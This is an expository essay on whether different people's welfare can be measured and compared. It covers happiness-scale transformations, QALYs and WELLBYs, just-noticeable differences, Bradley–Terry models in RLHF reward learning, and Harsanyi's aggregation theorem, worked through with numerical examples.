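Suppose everyone in one town answers 5, while in another town half the people answer 2 and half answer 7. The first town has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if people's true satisfaction is proportional to the square of their answer, the averages are 25 and 26.5, and the second town has the higher average. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that real surveys almost never rule out such reversals.

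They assume that happiness *h* in each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They replace *h* with *e*^(*ch*), which keeps everyone in the same order but widens the gaps at the top as *c* rises. Each group's average becomes exp(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2), so a group with a lower mean but more varied happiness has the higher average if *c* is large enough. The opposite stretching widens the gaps at the bottom and favours the group with less variation. The ranking of the two groups stays the same under every such stretching only if their standard deviations are exactly equal.

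In an online appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this method to nine well-known findings. One was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness doesn't seem to rise as the country grows richer. American surveys from 1973 to 2006 fit the paradox if happiness is normally distributed. But happiness varied less among Americans in richer years, so stretching the bottom of the scale raises average happiness in those years relative to the others. The relation between income and happiness turned positive at *c* = 0.68, but became statistically significant at the 5% level only at *c* = 2.25.

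Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* with a test for whether stretching the scale can reverse a finding. Stretching can't change the order of two towns if one has the larger share of people above every cut-off on the scale. The towns above fail this test because everyone in the first but only half of the second answers 3 or more, while nobody in the first but half of the second answers 6 or more. Kaiser and Vendrik also argued that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that people don't use it that way.

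In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this by asking 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to space the numbers 0 to 10 along a line the way they had pictured them when rating their own lives. The researchers ran the survey in April 2026 and scored unevenness from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17, and about 36% said they had wanted equal steps.

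They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. Some stretching could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but only about 25% if unevenness stayed within the range they considered plausible, up to 0.20. Almost none of the papers' main findings that had been statistically significant at the 5% level reversed within that range.

This helps researchers find out whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. But adding up gains and losses requires knowing their sizes, and the estimated sizes were much less stable. Data from a survey of 1.2 million Americans imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed, if the steps between ratings are equal. With unevenness of up to 0.20, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

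### Different people's scales

Kaiser and Lepinteur's calculations do not address whether a happiness rating of 6 means the same to different people. Bond and Lang tested this wherever their data allowed. Assuming that some normal or log-normal scale fits everyone, they rejected in every test the hypothesis that different groups report their happiness in the same way.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 American users of the online work platform MTurk to rate pictures from 0 to 100, for example by how dark a circle was. They also used vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases, such as a person with a certain quality of memory. Each person's answers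 were roughly a straight-line function of the average person's, so two numbers describe how someone uses the scale: a shifter, which moves all their answers up or down, and a stretcher, which spreads them out or squeezes them together.

Suppose the figures in the grant example are the residents' predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how satisfied they would be with each project. Ben rates two circles 32 and 68, while the average person rates them 30 and 70. His ratings equal 5 plus 0.9 times the average person's, so we convert his predictions to the average person's scale by subtracting 5 and dividing by 0.9. If Ana and Cleo already answer like the average person, the totals change from 160, 110 and 155 to 154.4, 115.6 and 155.6. The library's total is now higher than the park's because Ben rates the circles slightly closer to the middle of the scale than the average person does.

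A two-point difference in how someone rates a circle could easily be accidental. Benjamin and colleagues found that estimates for individuals are unreliable when each person answers only a few calibration questions, so they correct averages and other statistics for groups instead. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic characteristics, but it changed several results about anxiety. They estimated that differences in scale use and random error accounted for more than half of the variance in reported wellbeing between people.

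Vignettes and pictures each have drawbacks as calibration questions. People's average rating of the vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average rating of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the pictures, so vignettes may better capture how people rate wellbeing in particular. But the economist Angus Deaton objected that people may fill in missing details from their own lives, and a cheerful person may then rate a vignette highly because they imagine a happier situation. Pictures largely avoid this problem, but people may not rate happiness the way they rate circles.

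Neither kind of question resolves Jevons's doubt, because Ben could agree with everyone about circles and still feel ten times as much as Ana when both answer 7.

### Scales that change over time

The same problem arises when we compare answers from different decades. Average life satisfaction may have stayed flat because people got used to being richer, or because they became happier but also stricter about what counts as a 10.

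Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for stricter scoring in about 650,000 German survey responses from 1991 to 2022. If the scale stretches, the same misfortune should take fewer points off people's answers. The average effect of five life events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, shrank by about 35%. If a loss that once lowered answers by 1 point now lowers them by 0.65, the scale has become about 1.54 times as wide, and someone who still answers 7 could be about 54% more satisfied than before. Harrison estimates that true happiness could be up to 50% higher than reported. This assumes that the events hurt as much as they used to. Harrison adjusted for age and for how common each event was, but other changes could have made the events less painful.

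Prati and Senik (2026) used people's memories instead in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* Suppose someone rated their life a 6 five years ago and gives the same rating today, but now rates their life five years ago as a 4. By today's standards, their life has improved by 2 points. Using a correction of this kind that also allows for errors of memory, Prati and Senik estimated that Americans' satisfaction rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They also estimated that Ukrainians' satisfaction fell after the Russian invasion, although their average answer was the same in 2023 as in 2018.

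Prati and Senik acknowledge that getting used to a better life and scoring it more strictly would produce the same data, and they don't try to separate the two. A forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, argues against the stricter scoring explanation. If people had started scoring more strictly, their answers should have become less closely linked to what they do when unhappy.

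### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. A project that raises 200 people's answers by half a point for two years produces 200 WELLBYs. The British Treasury encourages officials to consider how policies affect life satisfaction, and Layard and Oparina call it the implicit objective of the Green Book. Analysts often convert points into money using the relation between income and life satisfaction. Unequal steps between points on the scale can therefore affect the result, as they do for unemployment.

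Adding WELLBYs gives a one-point gain the same weight whoever receives it. In August 2025, Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how much it matters to raise someone by one point from different starting levels, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100. The median answer fell to 72 for the step from 5 to 6 and 49 for the step from 9 to 10. Adding up the square roots of people's scores gives roughly the same weights. Suppose one project raises 100 people from 2 to 3 and another raises 150 people from 9 to 10. The second produces more WELLBYs, but if each gain is weighted by the median answers, the first is worth 100 steps from 2 to 3 and the second only 73.5.

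Many people struggled with the question, and 21% said it made no sense to them at all. That 21% showed no extra concern for people with low scores in their answers, and the overall figure understates the extra concern shown by people who fully understood the question.

Layard and Oparina treat the weights as a measure of how much people dislike inequality in wellbeing. But they told respondents to use their own understanding of each level, so someone might give the step from 2 to 3 a high weight because they think it is a bigger improvement, not because they want to give priority to the badly off. Both motives support the same weights. If respondents were adjusting for the size of the steps, a government that had already corrected for unequal steps would count that correction twice by applying these weights.

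### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists use a similar unit, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a score for the quality of health during it. They often find the score with a time trade-off. If someone is indifferent between 10 years in moderate pain and 6 years in full health, moderate pain scores 6/10 = 0.6 for that person. Researchers then average the scores of many people.

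Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0 for everyone. This is a normalization, since one person might enjoy a healthy year much more than another. Schneider and van Hout (2019) explain in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities* that the scale is usually justified as fair, on the grounds that people's capacity to enjoy health should not affect how much their views count. They argue that the scale is unfair by this standard, because people who are more willing to give up years of life have more influence on how the average ranks illnesses.

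Their example has two people, here called Hana and Ivan. Hana is reluctant to give up any of her lifetime, perhaps because she values her family or her faith regardless of her health.

| | Full health | Immobile | In pain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Ivan | 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1 | 0.615 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Schneider and van Hout's method | 1 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.35 |

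On the average scores, a year free of immobility is worth 0.385 QALYs and a year free of pain is worth 0.27, so mobility gets priority, as Ivan wants. Hana places immobility two thirds of the way up from her worst health state to her best, and pain one third of the way up. Ivan reverses these positions. Their relative preferences are equally strong, and Ivan's prevail only because his scores cover a range of 1.0 and hers a range of 0.3.

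Schneider and van Hout would apply the zero-one rule to each person's scores for the health states and then average the results, which makes immobility and pain tie. To return to the QALY scale, they would multiply these averages by the average range, 0.65, and add 0.35.

The time trade-off gives everyone the same gap between full health and death, while Schneider and van Hout's rescaling gives everyone the same gap between full health and the worst illness. No scale can do both for Hana and Ivan, because the gap between full health and the worst illness is 0.3 of the gap between full health and death for her, and the two gaps are equal for him. Schneider and van Hout have a good case if Hana hates being ill but has other reasons to live, but their method exaggerates her losses if she minds illness less than Ivan does. Her trade-offs between years and health are consistent with both explanations.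 The last step of their method averages Hana's and Ivan's ranges in healthy years, so it still assumes that a healthy year counts the same for both people.

### Pleasure on a ratio scale

The cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms offer a way to measure pleasure without assuming that people's scales match. Browning and Veit (2021) describe it in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, a review of Narens and Skyrms's 2020 book. Narens and Skyrms adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's method by replacing probability with time. Instead of a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, they use an episode in which pleasure has one intensity for a third of the time and another for the rest. A person's preferences between episodes then fix the relative sizes of the intensities. The zero is the intensity at which an episode is worth as much to the person as no episode, so it separates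 pleasure from pain.

This gives each person a ratio scale, like a scale of length, where only the unit is arbitrary. We still can't add two people's pleasures, but we can multiply them. Suppose one option gives two people pleasures of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 1. The second has the larger sum, 10 against 8, but the first has the larger product, 16 against 9. If we triple the second person's numbers, the first option now has the larger sum, 16 against 12, but both products triple, so their order doesn't change.

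Multiplying people's pleasures has serious drawbacks. Narens and Skyrms see no obvious way to combine one person's pleasure with another's pain, and most hard decisions involve both. We also can't use products to compare groups with different members. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking can depend on whether we multiply before or after averaging. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people get 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. The product is 9 either way, which is worse than the 16 from a certain 4 and 4. But if we first work out each person's expected pleasure, both have 5 and the product is 25, which is better than 16.

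Their other proposal keeps the sum but has people discuss how much each person's units should count until they agree on an exchange rate. Narens and Skyrms think there is no fact about the right rate, so the agreement expresses how people want to treat one another. It could also reflect how willing they are to exploit one another. Since a small change in Ben's rate can change the result in the grant example, residents who already know the projects have a reason to argue for the rate that suits them.

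Browning and Veit doubt that the rate is only a convention. They think people's similar brains and shared evolutionary history could make it a fact that one person's pain is more intense than another's. They agree that nobody can yet measure this and that science may never be able to.

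## Noticeable differences and choice noise as units

Using the same rating scale does not ensure that people share the same unit. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth proposed counting every just-noticeable increase in pleasure as equal, whoever feels it. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person reliably detects. He regarded the equality of these increases as an unprovable first principle.

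### Measuring a noticeable difference

The method comes from Ernst Weber's work on perception in the 1830s. A person holds two weights and guesses which is heavier. When the weights are almost equal, the person is right about half the time, and as the gap grows, the success rate rises toward 100%. The experimenter picks a success rate, usually 75%, and the smallest gap that reaches it is the just-noticeable difference. According to Weber's law, this gap is a fixed proportion of the starting weight. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need 204 grams to notice a change from 200.

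If the law held for income and the threshold were 1%, someone with an income of £10,000 would notice a change of £100, but someone with £100,000 would notice only a change of £1,000 or more. Counting noticeable steps would therefore make an extra pound worth a tenth as much to the richer person, which matches the familiar method of weighting pounds in inverse proportion to income (η = 1).

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, apply the idea to preferences in general. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Duncan Luce, nobody can taste the difference between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, or between one grain and two, but most people care whether their coffee is sweet. Standard theory assumes that someone who is indifferent at every step must be indifferent between the first cup and the last. Argenziano and Gilboa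 drop this assumption. They describe each person by a utility function *u* and a threshold δ, and the person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is greater than δ. The number of thresholds between two options is then almost fixed, though utility can still be stretched or squeezed within a single step.

In the grant example, Ana is indifferent between the pool and a 10% chance of the park. Suppose she picks a 15% chance of the park over the pool 75% of the time. Her just-noticeable difference is then 5 points on her scale. Suppose it is also 5 points for Ben but 4 for Cleo, and that each person's steps are the same size all the way up. Counting steps from each resident's least favourite project gives:

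| | Points per step | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Cleo | 4 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | | 35 | 22 | 36 |

The library wins because Cleo chooses slightly more consistently than the others.

The 75% success rate is a convention, and choosing a different rate can change the comparison. Suppose Ana and Ben both reach 75% at a gap of 5 points, but Ana reaches 90% at 10 points and Ben at 20. Their points count equally if we use 75%, but each of Ana's points counts twice as much as each of Ben's if we use 90%.

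### Ng's defence

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reports in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that he derived Edgeworth's principle from the fact that nobody is infinitely sensitive, together with axioms he finds compelling. He adds that the calculation must allow for how long each pleasure lasts.

Like Ian Little, Ng regards comparisons between people as judgements of fact. Someone who wanted to minimize total welfare could agree that a policy helps one person more than it hurts another, and reject the policy for that reason. But even if these comparisons are factual, it doesn't follow that the smallest pleasure Ana can notice is as large as the smallest Ben can notice. Ng thinks such a comparison is possible in principle because minds have a biological basis, so there is no soul whose feelings evidence could never reveal.

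He admits that, in practice, measuring comparable utilities is far harder than finding out how people rank their options. For many policy decisions, he would instead add up willingness to pay and count each dollar equally, whoever receives it.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa derive Edgeworth's weights from a condition on society's preferences, which they call Consistency. Society has its own utility function and its own threshold, which they set at 1. When a change affects only Ana's goods, society must prefer it if and only if Ana does. The same applies to everyone else.

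The main steps of the proof are short:

1. Raise Ana's utility by exactly one just-noticeable difference. She doesn't prefer the change, so society's utility can rise by at most 1.
2. Raise it by slightly more than that. She now prefers the change, so society's utility must rise by more than 1.
3. Society's utility changes continuously, so one just-noticeable difference for Ana must raise it by exactly 1.
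4. The same is true for everyone else, from any starting point. If two allocations differ by a whole number of steps for each person, the difference in society's utility is therefore the number of steps gained minus the number lost.

Among allocations that are whole steps apart, society's utility is a constant plus Σ *u*ᵢ/δᵢ, and each person's social weight is 1/δᵢ. Between those allocations, society's utility only has to rise continuously with each person's utility. The theorem assumes that everyone's utility can rise or fall without limit and that a person's threshold depends only on their own goods.

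Consistency is more restrictive than the similar requirement that society should prefer whatever helps someone and harms no one. Any positive weights satisfy that requirement, but only one set satisfies Consistency. Suppose society counts each of Ben's steps double. A gain of 0.6 steps for Ben then raises society's utility by 1.2, so society prefers a change that Ben can't notice. Raising society's threshold to 2 would prevent this, but society would then not prefer a gain of 1.5 steps for Ana, even though she notices it.

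The condition therefore assumes that everyone's thresholds should be treated equally. Someone who doubts that the smallest gain Ana notices matters as much as the smallest gain Ben notices has the same reason to doubt Consistency. Argenziano and Gilboa claim in the published version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2019), that data on consumer choices are enough for comparisons between people. Such data can reveal the thresholds, but equating them is a moral decision. They are careful about this in the working paper, where they state that noticeable differences give comparisons an empirical meaning and argue separately that the comparisons are attractive.

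### Finer discrimination and greater welfare

Their argument includes a parking example. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk, and only one of them can have the space next to their office. If using the other space means climbing two steps, the difference is below Bob's threshold but well above Jim's, so counting noticeable differences gives Jim the space. This is the right answer, but we could also reach it by comparing the time and effort the steps would take each man.

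In their other example, a connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many more steps between the bottles than the layperson does, so she gets the better one. Argenziano and Gilboa expect many readers to find this unfair, since the connoisseur has probably had more than her share of good wine already. They suggest that a model covering several periods might give the layperson the better bottle, because he could learn to appreciate it and would then notice more steps. But if he is never going to learn, the connoisseur still gets the better wine every time.

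A more basic problem is that the number of steps depends on how finely someone discriminates as well as on how much they have at stake. Suppose Ana used to notice 20 steps between no pain and her worst headache, and has learned to notice 40. If her worst headache feels as bad as it always did, curing it is no more valuable than before, but Edgeworth's rule now gives the cure twice as much weight.

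Edgeworth's defenders can reply that the unit is a noticeable difference in *pleasure*, so learning to tell two wines apart adds nothing unless the drinker also enjoys one of them more. This answers the wine and pitch examples but not the headache, because Ana has learned to notice differences in the pain itself. The objection shows that a count of steps can change while welfare stays the same, though it doesn't prove that people's smallest noticeable pleasures differ in size.

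### Choice noise in the Bradley–Terry model

Economists and statisticians use a closely related unit when they model inconsistent choices. In a random utility model, a person comparing *x* and *y* acts as if they add random noise to the utility of each and pick whichever comes out higher. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. This gives the Bradley–Terry model:

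P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their utilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, the option with higher utility has a 75% chance, which is the usual threshold for a just-noticeable difference. One just-noticeable difference is therefore about 1.10 units for everyone, so adding up people's Bradley–Terry utilities counts each person's just-noticeable differences equally, as Edgeworth proposed.

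The unit is the amount of noise in a person's choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying someone's utilities and their noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A person who almost always picks *x* may care a lot about the difference between *x* and the alternative, or may just be paying attention. The paper deals with this by requiring the weights on different rewards to add up to 1 and then estimating the noise separately. Doing this for several people would replace one convention about the size of their units with another.

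Suppose one user picks *x* over *y* 99% of the time and two others pick *y* 80% of the time. Solving the formula for the utility gap gives ln(P/(1 − P)):

| | Picks *x* | Utility of *x* minus utility of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 99% | +4.60 |
| User 2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| User 3 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Average | 46% | +0.61 |

The average utility favours *x*, but *y* wins 54% of the pooled comparisons. If user 1 is just more careful, with half as much noise as the others, then user 1's gap is 2.30 in the others' units instead of 4.60. The average becomes −0.16, so both measures favour *y*.

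The average is also very sensitive to choice rates near 100%. If user 1 picked *x* 94% of the time, the average would be slightly below zero, and at 99.9% it would be 1.38. Reliably distinguishing 99% from 99.9% would take thousands of answers. A user who never picked *y* would have an infinite gap.

### Rewards fitted to many people's answers

Developers of language models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a numerical reward to their choices, then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a loss based on Bradley–Terry the most common way to fit this reward, and warns that people's choices also reflect time pressure and ambiguous questions. The noise from these sources has little to do with how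 much anyone cares.

The usual procedure fits one reward to everyone's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when people's preferences differ, the Bradley–Terry model also assumes a way of combining them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward, has the same problem.

In the three-user case, a single reward has to match the pooled rate of 46%, so it puts *x* 0.15 *below* *y*. Three users who each picked *x* 46% of the time would produce the same pooled rate, and for them −0.15 would be the correct average. If each comparison comes from a different anonymous user, we can't tell these two groups apart, however much data we collect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three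 or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

#### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled reward ranks options by how often each beats the others on average, which is equivalent to the Borda count. This result assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to come up and that there is unlimited data.

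This can differ from adding utilities, as the grant example shows. Suppose 20 points on each resident's scale equal one unit of choice noise, and the town asks all three residents about each pair of projects many times.

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility, in units of noise | 8.00 | 5.50 | 7.75 |
| Share of comparisons won | 52% | 43% | 55% |

The park has the highest total, but the pooled reward is higher for the library. Ana prefers the park to the library by 5 units and picks it 99% of the time. Cleo prefers the library to the park by only 2 units, but she still picks it 88% of the time. Ana's extra 3 units barely affect the result, because a choice rate can't go above 100%.

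Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from this information and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units, but the reward learned from everyone's pooled comparisons is lower when the chatbot includes it. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Pooling does recover this ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. They acknowledge that ranking by average utility can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

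The Borda result doesn't require comparable utilities, because it only describes how choice rates become a ranking. But anyone who calls that ranking a mistake because a lower-ranked option has higher average utility assumes that different people's utilities can be averaged.

#### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks *x* over *y* with the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)), where β is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

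(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β)/(1 − *e*^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5, because weak preferences have too much influence. With β at 5, a user with a utility gap of 1 picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, which is 49.3 percentage points above chance. A user with a gap of 0.01 picks theirs 51.25% of the time, 1.25 points above chance, but a hundred such users together contribute 125 points. They have the same total at stake as the first user but about 2.5 times the influence.

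Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee on distortion. Its goal is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons. The distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, as they normally do. In the three-user case, Nash learning also leads to *y* rather than *x*, because *y* wins most comparisons.

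In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that under certain assumptions the standard fit weights each user by the average of P(1 − P) over the comparisons, where P is the probability that the user picks a given option. P(1 − P) is 0.0099 for a choice someone makes 99% of the time and 0.16 for one they make 80% of the time, so the most decisive users count least. Their alternative fits a utility function that agrees with as many individual answers as possible, rather than matching the choice rates. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric.

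They tested it on 200 simulated people, built from interviews with real people, and 43,834 pairs of responses. The fitted utility ranked just under 8% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 13% for the standard method, and the angle between the fitted and true weights fell from 63° to 41°. The simulated population was not symmetric, so the method can work even when its symmetry assumption is false. It still fails for our three users, whose departures from the average are +3.99, −1.99 and −1.99, because most answers favor *y* and the method therefore chooses it.

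*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues. Its method can give different responses to different groups of users, and it achieves the same worst-case bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, the group's distortion can approach 1, meaning no loss. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The test treats the ratings as utilities on a common scale, so the doubts about whether people use rating scales in the same way apply here too.

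#### What a shared noise level assumes

Gölz, Aouad, Brodkey and their colleagues all assume that a utility gap of one unit makes everyone's choices equally consistent. The town could solve the problem of pooling by asking Ana, Ben and Cleo thousands of questions each and keeping their answers separate. It would then know each resident's utility gaps in units of that resident's own noise, but it would still have to decide whether those units are equal.

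Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, let the system's designer make that decision. They multiply each person's Bradley–Terry utility by a social weight, chosen by the designer, before adding. A designer who thinks user 1 is twice as careful as the others could give that user half the weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider people who exaggerate their preferences on purpose, which is a problem for any scale based on reports.

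Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid adding utilities. They fit several reward functions and weight them to match how people's preferences split. If 46% of people prefer response *x* to response *y*, the reward functions that score *x* higher should have 46% of the total weight. Developers can then train a separate model on each reward function and let users choose a model or see answers from all of them. This requires no common unit, but it suits a chatbot, which can answer people differently, better than a town that can afford only one project.

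## Harsanyi's weighted sum and how far its weights can be fixed

Harsanyi also had an argument for adding utilities that doesn't require an impartial observer to imagine being other people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, introduced his aggregation theorem, which starts from people's preferences between lotteries. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version with these assumptions:

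- Each person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- Society's preferences meet them too. These can be the preferences of an official or of anyone else who judges on society's behalf.
- Society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers one of them if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other (strong Pareto).

The theorem concludes that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities plus a constant, Σ *w*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ + *c*.

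### Why the formula is a sum

If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.

A coin toss between the park and the pool gives Ana an expected utility of 55, Ben 50 and Cleo 30, halfway between their utilities for the park (100, 0, 60) and the pool (10, 100, 0). Society's preferences also meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so its utility for the coin toss is halfway between its utilities for the two projects. The same holds for any odds and any pair of lotteries, so society's utility changes in a straight line between any two lists of individual utilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like that. If a change helps Ana and leaves everyone else indifferent, strong Pareto requires society's utility to rise,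 so Ana's weight is positive.

That last step assumes that some change affects only Ana. Karni and Weymark call the general condition Independent Prospects. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. The grant example can't meet this condition with only three projects. Weights of 1.707 for Ana, 1.929 for Ben and 1.489 for Cleo raise every project's total by 100, from 160, 110 and 155 to 260, 210 and 255, so they rank all lotteries between the projects exactly as equal weights do.

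A fourth option solves this problem. Suppose the town could also build nothing, and each resident thinks this is exactly as bad as their least favourite project, so it scores 0 for everyone. Society's preferences then determine the ratios between the weights.

### Why the weights stay open

Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, and each of the town's three projects ranks first under some set of positive weights. The theorem gives the town a type of formula, a weighted sum, but doesn't rule out any of the projects.

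Some economists, including Ken Binmore, read the weights as a record of the comparisons the official has already made. If the official is indifferent about a change that gives Ana 10 points and costs Ben 5, each of Ben's points must count twice as much as each of Ana's. Karni and Weymark point out that such weights depend on the scales we happened to choose. If we double all of Ben's numbers, the same official gives Ana and Ben equal weights. We can't tell from the weights whether the official favours Ben until someone justifies the scales.

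The weights become determinate if we assume comparisons between people from the start. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, begin with a single ranking that covers comparisons both within and between lives, and prove that it determines society's ranking. If the initial ranking satisfies expected utility theory, society must maximize expected total utility. The result is useful to someone who can already compare Ana with Ben, but it doesn't explain how to make that comparison.

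### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need not measure welfare. John Weymark later developed the objection in more detail.

Suppose two people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare. A welfare of 100 then has a utility of 10, 25 has a utility of 5, and 0 has a utility of 0, so each person is indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0. One policy gives one person a welfare of 100 and the other 0, and a second policy gives them 25 each. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for both policies, but total welfare is 100 under the first and 50 under the second.

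Weymark added that the sum itself depends on the convention of representing preferences by expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions restrict only how people rank lotteries, and if someone's utilities are not negative, the square of their expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order. If we use these squares instead, society's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the numbers representing people's preferences, although nobody's preferences have changed.

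#### Whether welfare had a scale before lotteries

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was a separate quantity of welfare that his utilities could fail to measure. The early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but she thinks their words "welfare" and "happiness" were too imprecise to determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make such comparisons precise and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on that reading.

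Greaves quotes an exchange in which Sen and Harsanyi hardly seem to understand each other. Sen says that his welfare numbers reflect introspection and need not predict anyone's choices. Harsanyi replies that anyone who maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities but refuses to call them welfare is just hiding their utilitarianism. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity is meaningful only if we can measure it, while Sen may have thought intuition was enough. She rejects both views.

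Greaves's defence works better for preference theorists than for hedonists. If pleasure has an intensity and a duration, there may be a fact about whether one improvement contains twice as much pleasure as another, and people's attitudes to risk might not reflect it. Narens and Skyrms try to measure such a quantity by replacing probabilities with lengths of time. Greaves also accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* sum of welfare.

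#### Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Fleurbaey and Mongin assume for the sake of argument that welfare is a separate quantity. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and ask what follows if this person's preferences between lotteries also meet Harsanyi's conditions.

In the square-root example, the utilitarian would rather give one person 100 and the other 0 than give both 25, whoever gets the 100. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the utilitarian must therefore prefer tossing a coin to decide who gets the 100 to giving both people 25. But both people are indifferent between the coin toss and a certain 25, so the Pareto condition requires the utilitarian to be indifferent too, which contradicts that preference.

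Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that this conflict disappears only if each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Suppose we move one unit of welfare from Ana to Ben. Total welfare stays the same, so the utilitarian's weighted sum of utilities must too. Ana's weighted utility must therefore fall by as much as Ben's rises, however well off each of them was before. That is possible only if every unit of welfare adds the same amount of weighted utility. The proof assumes that welfare ranks outcomes as people's preferences do, that it varies continuously, and that people's interests differ enough.

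Any official who meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore maximizes a weighted sum of welfare. The weights can be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

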